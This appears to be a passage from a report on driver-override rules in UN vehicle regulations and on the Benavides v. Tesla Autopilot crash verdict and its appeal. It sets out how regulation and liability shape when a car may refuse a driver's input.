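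Most drivers who use automation today supervise a Level 2 system, and Regulation 157 doesn't apply to them. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in the Official Journal of the European Union, covers these systems. The driver remains responsible throughout, even when the system starts a manoeuvre itself. The system must assist "without limiting the driver's ability to intervene at any given time", and the driver can intervene with the steering, brake, accelerator or transmission.

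This is a much stronger commitment to driver override than in Regulation 157 because the roles differ. A Level 3 system must itself avoid causing a crash, whereas a Level 2 driver is responsible for the result and so must be able to override the system. The same car may still have emergency braking and lane keeping, which operate under the device rules described earlier.

Regulation 171 also requires the car to monitor its driver, by checking for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both. The main purpose is to keep the driver involved. If the driver ignores the car's warnings, it comes to a stop. According to the regulation, such monitoring can't directly detect a driver who is facing the road but thinking about something else.

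In case A, then, a Level 2 driver shouldn't have been looking at a phone, and the car should already have warned him. If he swerves anyway, the assistance system yields to his steering, which is what the driver in case B needs.

### The 2026 rules for automated driving systems

Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping on motorways. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, including driverless cars in cities. Their central requirement is that a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

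The rules exist in parallel as UN Regulation 185, under the 1958 agreement, and Global Technical Regulation 26, under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. According to The Korea Herald, the 1998 agreement doesn't require countries to recognise one another's approvals.

Reports differ on when Regulation 185 takes effect. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to enter into force in roughly a month, while an official involved in the work told AFP that it would be January 2027. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, supports the later date. It gives countries six months to object. If more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object, the regulation fails. Otherwise, it is adopted and enters into force at the end of January 2027.

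For handoffs, the main distinction is whether a system needs a fallback user, a person who must be ready to take over when prompted. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes an SAE proposal to clarify this distinction. One type of system can hand the driving to a fallback user, while the other never depends on one, even if there are people in the car. Both types must aim to stop somewhere safe and legal after leaving the conditions they were designed for.

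The new rules may also change whether driver input works by default. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), written shortly before the vote, gives disabling the manual controls while the system is active as an example of a safeguard against foreseeable misuse. Under Regulation 157, the controls keep working and the system can refuse an input only in particular circumstances. Disabling them would block all manual input while the system was driving. This would prevent case A until the handoff began, but it would also stop the driver in case B from steering round the tyre. Disabling the controls is plainly right when a child is in the front seat of a driverless taxi, but it is harder to justify for a fallback user whom the car has just asked to take over. The rules also require systems to manage transitions to manual control.

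The treatment of where the driver is looking is more careful than in Regulation 157. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes a change to the provision on whether the user is looking at the area relevant to the driving task, which the drafting group has accepted. The accompanying guidance divides that area into zones, including the windscreen, the side windows and each mirror. Depending on the system and the situation, a user might need to have looked at one zone or several. If a driver is about to move left, a car could require a glance at the left mirror, which the driver in case A hadn't given. But the guidance creates no new obligations, so a manufacturer could argue that one zone was enough.

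In May 2026, the group drafting the rules on handoffs listed deactivation, and transitions from automated driving to driver assistance, among the provisions it wanted to amend or improve. Such a transition may leave the driver unsure who is steering. Regulation 157 forbids the car from switching to driver assistance automatically when lane keeping ends, except for a temporary steering aid that fades out. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's final proposals for its next phase are due by January 2029.

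### Thresholds and proof left to manufacturers

The 5 m/s² figure in Regulation 157 defines how close a collision must be before the system may suppress an input, but not how certain the system must be that the collision will happen. One manufacturer might suppress steering when it calculates a 60% chance of a crash, and another might wait for 99%. Both could claim to have detected an imminent collision risk. The first would wrongly suppress steering more often, unless its sensors were much better.

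Manufacturers also choose the force and duration of the steering threshold and how the car responds to a refused input. The car might cancel the steering or reduce it by half, and it might brake at the same time or hold its speed. The regulation lists what the car must indicate to the driver, including takeover requests, failures and emergency manoeuvres. A suppressed input isn't on that list, so a driver whose steering has no effect may get no explanation unless the suppression is part of an emergency manoeuvre.

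After a severe failure, a manufacturer may use override strategies other than the usual ones. It has to declare them, and an independent technical service assesses whether they allow a safe handoff. This flexibility makes sense when a failed motor can no longer respond to the steering wheel. But a driver most needs to overrule a system when it is faulty, as Carey argued about the off switch, so the assessors should check that these strategies don't depend on the part that has failed.

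The technical service also reviews the thresholds and the manufacturer's reasons for them. A manufacturer can easily show on a test track that its car blocks a turn into an occupied lane. Proving that the car won't block a correct swerve is much harder, because the worst cases involve hazards that the car's sensors miss. The test would have to include such hazards deliberately, as Alzamili's simulator experiment did.

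Regulation 185 relies even more on the manufacturer's own argument. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it puts more weight on a safety case, audited safety management and monitoring after sale than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured set of claims, with evidence for each, that an authority or assessor reviews. One claim could be that the system very rarely suppresses a correct emergency input, and supporting it would take hundreds of realistic emergencies.

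The draft guidance calls for test users whose skills and behaviour resemble those of the likely users, not only engineers. It also encourages manufacturers to explain how they chose the number of participants. Testing with such users would help reveal a driver model that is inaccurate for older drivers or people with a tremor, but only if enough of them took part.

Monitoring after sale could catch refusals that the tests missed. Both Regulation 157 and the new rules require cars to store data on automated driving, and under Regulation 157 investigators must be able to determine from the data how the system and the driver interacted. A record that the driver steered left and the system held the lane would show a refusal. To judge whether the refusal was right, investigators would also need to know what was on the road, and a log of the system's detections would not include the tyre in case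 B.

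## Liability when the car let the driver's input prevail

The driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for the driving, but the manufacturer may still have to pay damages when the car carries out a bad input. In August 2025, a Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash in which the driver had his foot on the accelerator and his eyes off the road. According to Insurance Journal, it was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system.

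### The crash in Key Largo

The most detailed public account is the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, in which Judge Beth Bloom decided which claims and experts the jury could hear. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S along Card Sound Road, a two-lane road with few lights. Autopilot was steering, and its cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that type of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

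The road ended at a T-junction. The car ran the stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he suffered serious injuries.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It didn't warn McGee about any of them, and it didn't brake, although its collision warning and emergency braking could both work at up to 90 mph.

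McGee never pressed the accelerator more than 20% of the way down. Both sides agreed that this overrode the 45 mph limit and left Autopilot at least partly engaged. They disagreed about whether it also switched off Autopilot's control of the car's speed and the emergency braking. After a driver overrides the cruise control for six seconds, the display shows a warning that the cruise control will not brake. McGee got that warning more than a minute before the crash.

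| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 66 s | The display warned that cruise control would not brake |
| At least 11 s | The junction came into clear view, 1,000 feet away |
| 5.8 s | The Tahoe was 525 feet away, the range the owner's manual gives for the collision warning |
| 1.73 s | Full braking could only just have prevented the crash |
| 1.65 s | Autopilot shut itself off and displayed an alert |

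The three middle rows are calculations that assume a steady 62 mph, and the full-braking row also assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s². On those assumptions, Autopilot shut off just after the last moment when anyone could have stopped the car in time. An audible warning at 525 feet might have been enough, since the drivers in Gold's experiment who had five seconds' warning first braked after about two seconds.

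### The alleged defects

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have restricted where Autopilot worked. The owner's manual said Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on almost anywhere. The car used its location to set the 45 mph limit, so Tesla could have used the same information to block Autopilot on Card Sound Road. General Motors already confined its Super Cruise system to suitable roads.

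They also argued that Autopilot monitored drivers badly. It checked for force on the steering wheel, and a driver who ignored repeated warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. But McGee could clear a strikeout by pulling over, shifting into Park and then back into Drive. He had 23 strikeouts in three months and usually used Autopilot again within a few minutes. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

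Alan Moore, an engineer testifying for the plaintiffs, said that a one-week suspension after each strikeout would have prevented the crash. Tesla replied that suspensions would have changed the timing of McGee's later strikeouts, so nobody could know whether he would have had Autopilot that night. Bloom found this persuasive but left the question to the jury. Tesla's reply is weaker against Moore's other argument, that the threat of losing Autopilot for a week would have made McGee pay more attention. Tesla has since introduced suspensions of this kind.

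The experts gave less support to the claim that the car should have warned McGee or braked. Moore conceded that the Tahoe's angle, the darkness and the car's speed had probably contributed to the emergency systems' failure to respond. Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' other expert, couldn't tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed by itself. Tesla said that it had designed these systems for a vehicle ahead in the same lane and that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash. Its expert tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo to support this. Bloom excluded his daytime tests but allowed those in which the cars approached the side of a vehicle at night.

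In 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, explained why a car might brake earlier with Autopilot on. When the driver is steering, the car can't predict whether he is about to swerve, so it waits until the last second to brake. When Autopilot is steering, the car already has its planned path. Musk was speaking generally, not describing the 2019 model, but by his reasoning the car in Key Largo had little reason to delay braking in case the driver swerved.

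### What counts as a defect

The jury didn't have to find that Tesla had been careless. Under strict liability, a manufacturer is responsible for harm that a defective product causes, even if it took reasonable care. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design:

- Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way.
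- Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe.

Bloom held that the plaintiffs could rely on consumer expectations alone. Tesla therefore couldn't win just by showing that no other car would have stopped, although Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the product was made.

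The plaintiffs also had to show that a defect was a substantial cause of the crash, but not that it was the only cause or the main one. Causation was probably Tesla's strongest defense. McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking and that he knew it was his job to stop. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot, as other drivers had at the same junction. But McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who is responsible for the voyage but expects the first mate to be able to take over.

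### Would a driver expect the car to take back control?

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), four business groups argue that ordinary consumers would not expect a car to retake control while they were steering and accelerating. This reasonably describes most driving. A driver who presses the accelerator in an ordinary car with cruise control expects to control the speed, and McGee's display had indicated that the car would not brake.

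But it doesn't quite fit this crash. The brief describes McGee as steering with one hand, whereas Bloom's order records that the car "continued to steer" while McGee pressed the accelerator. He was also pressing it lightly, and carmakers usually don't treat that as a decision to cancel emergency braking unless the pedal is floored. A driver who speeds up slightly while the car steers might well still expect it to brake for a pedestrian.

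The business groups also warn that braking for hazards outside the lane would make cars brake for threats that aren't there and cause rear-end collisions. That is a sound objection to automatic braking, as the complaints about false braking suggest. It is a weaker objection to an audible warning, and it doesn't apply to restricting Autopilot to suitable roads or suspending drivers who misuse it.

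They add that Tesla might have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance at all, so the verdict could discourage carmakers from adding safety features. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers disagrees. It told the appeals court that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Neither effect is easy to measure from a single verdict.

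### The verdict and the appeal

The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% on Tesla. It valued the harm at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million going to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Before the trial, Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

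In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She said that the evidence more than supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit (case 26-10858). The plaintiffs responded in September that the jury had enough evidence to find that McGee misunderstood how safe Autopilot was and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still open on 9 November 2026, when *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming the crash on McGee's recklessness.

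The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the compensatory damages. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla on this point only, notes that the plaintiffs tried the case entirely on strict liability, which requires no fault, while punitive damages require intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In 2025, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, partly because Tesla had met industry standards and warned drivers against misuse.

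Florida also caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. The cap is $387 million if it is based on the full $129 million, which would let the award stand, but about $128 million if it is based only on Tesla's share. Florida's attorney general supports the lower figure if the court doesn't throw out the award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

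### What the jury did not decide

The verdict doesn't establish that cars must override their drivers. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would have made it unavailable to McGee, and a one-week suspension might have done the same. In either case he would have been driving an ordinary car that accelerated when he pressed the pedal. An audible warning would also have left him in control. Only automatic braking would have overridden his use of the accelerator, and a jury could find Tesla liable without deciding that the car should have braked.

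The business groups' brief interprets the verdict as accepting all three of the plaintiffs' design complaints, including the lack of automatic braking. Even if that is right, the case involved a distracted driver whose car was steering itself towards hazards it had detected. A jury might reach a different conclusion about an attentive driver who floors the accelerator to clear a junction. Other courts don't have to follow a jury's findings, though a ruling from the Eleventh Circuit would carry more weight.

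### Who was in control

The car's data show that Autopilot steered and McGee set the speed until 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot shut off for a reason the car didn't record. A record of only whether Autopilot was on at impact would have been accurate but misleading, because McGee was reaching for his phone and couldn't have taken over in that time.

NHTSA reported in 2022 that, in 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles, Autopilot had given up control on average less than one second before the first impact. Investigators therefore have to look further back than the moment of impact. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The late shutoffs don't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to escape blame, since a system may shut off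 because it has just detected a situation it can't handle.

NHTSA later concluded that Autopilot's warnings didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the agency found crashes across every version of Tesla's hardware in which the driver took evasive action late or not at all. The agency blamed a mismatch between how much control Autopilot took and how weakly it checked that the driver was paying attention.

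Crash data can establish what the driver pressed and when, but not always why the car responded as it did. Both sides in *Benavides* had logs and video showing that the car had detected the Tahoe, but they still disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. The people who need the data must also be able to get them. According to Electrek, Tesla told the plaintiffs that some of the crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved them, and the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025.

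### When the car was wrong to refuse

A manufacturer can also face claims because its machine overrode someone who was right. In the clearest example, from aviation, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the families of people killed in the second 737 MAX crash, in which the flight-control software MCAS had overridden the pilots. Boeing also agreed not to blame the pilots.

Carmakers have faced lawsuits over false braking. Nissan owners in several US states sued, saying their cars' emergency braking came on with nothing in the way. In 2024, a federal appeals court set aside a decision that had let them sue as groups. Nissan had updated the software over time, which made it harder to show that all the cars shared one defect. The owners mainly wanted compensation for buying a defective car. A driver injured because his car blocked a correct swerve would have a different claim.

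Suppose the car blocked the driver's turn in case B of the motorway example, held its lane and hit the tyre. Under the consumer-expectations test, the driver would have a strong argument, because people expect a car to turn when they turn the wheel. The manufacturer could reply under the risk-utility test that blocking turns prevents more crashes than it causes. The driver might answer that the car should have braked or only resisted the steering. He would also need evidence of the tyre, such as dashcam footage or damage to the car, because the car's log would show an empty road.

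If he proved it, the manufacturer would have no careless driver to share the blame with. This could make carmakers too reluctant to refuse an input. Suppose a manufacturer pays a share s of the harm when its car wrongly obeys, and all of the harm when it wrongly refuses. With C, D and q as before, refusing is cheaper for the manufacturer only if

q > D / (sC + D)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, paying only Tesla's 33% share of the compensation would raise the manufacturer's threshold from 50% to 75%.

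Punitive damages reverse this. Tesla's total liability of $243 million was almost twice the $129 million the jury awarded for the harm itself. If a manufacturer expected to pay that much whenever its car wrongly let the driver's input prevail, its threshold would fall to about 35%. With the lower cap on punitive damages, it would be about 43%.

In practice, the incentives are weaker and harder to predict, because most cases settle or never reach a court. Mistaken refusals may also be harder to prove, and if only half of them led to payment, the 75% threshold would fall to about 60%.
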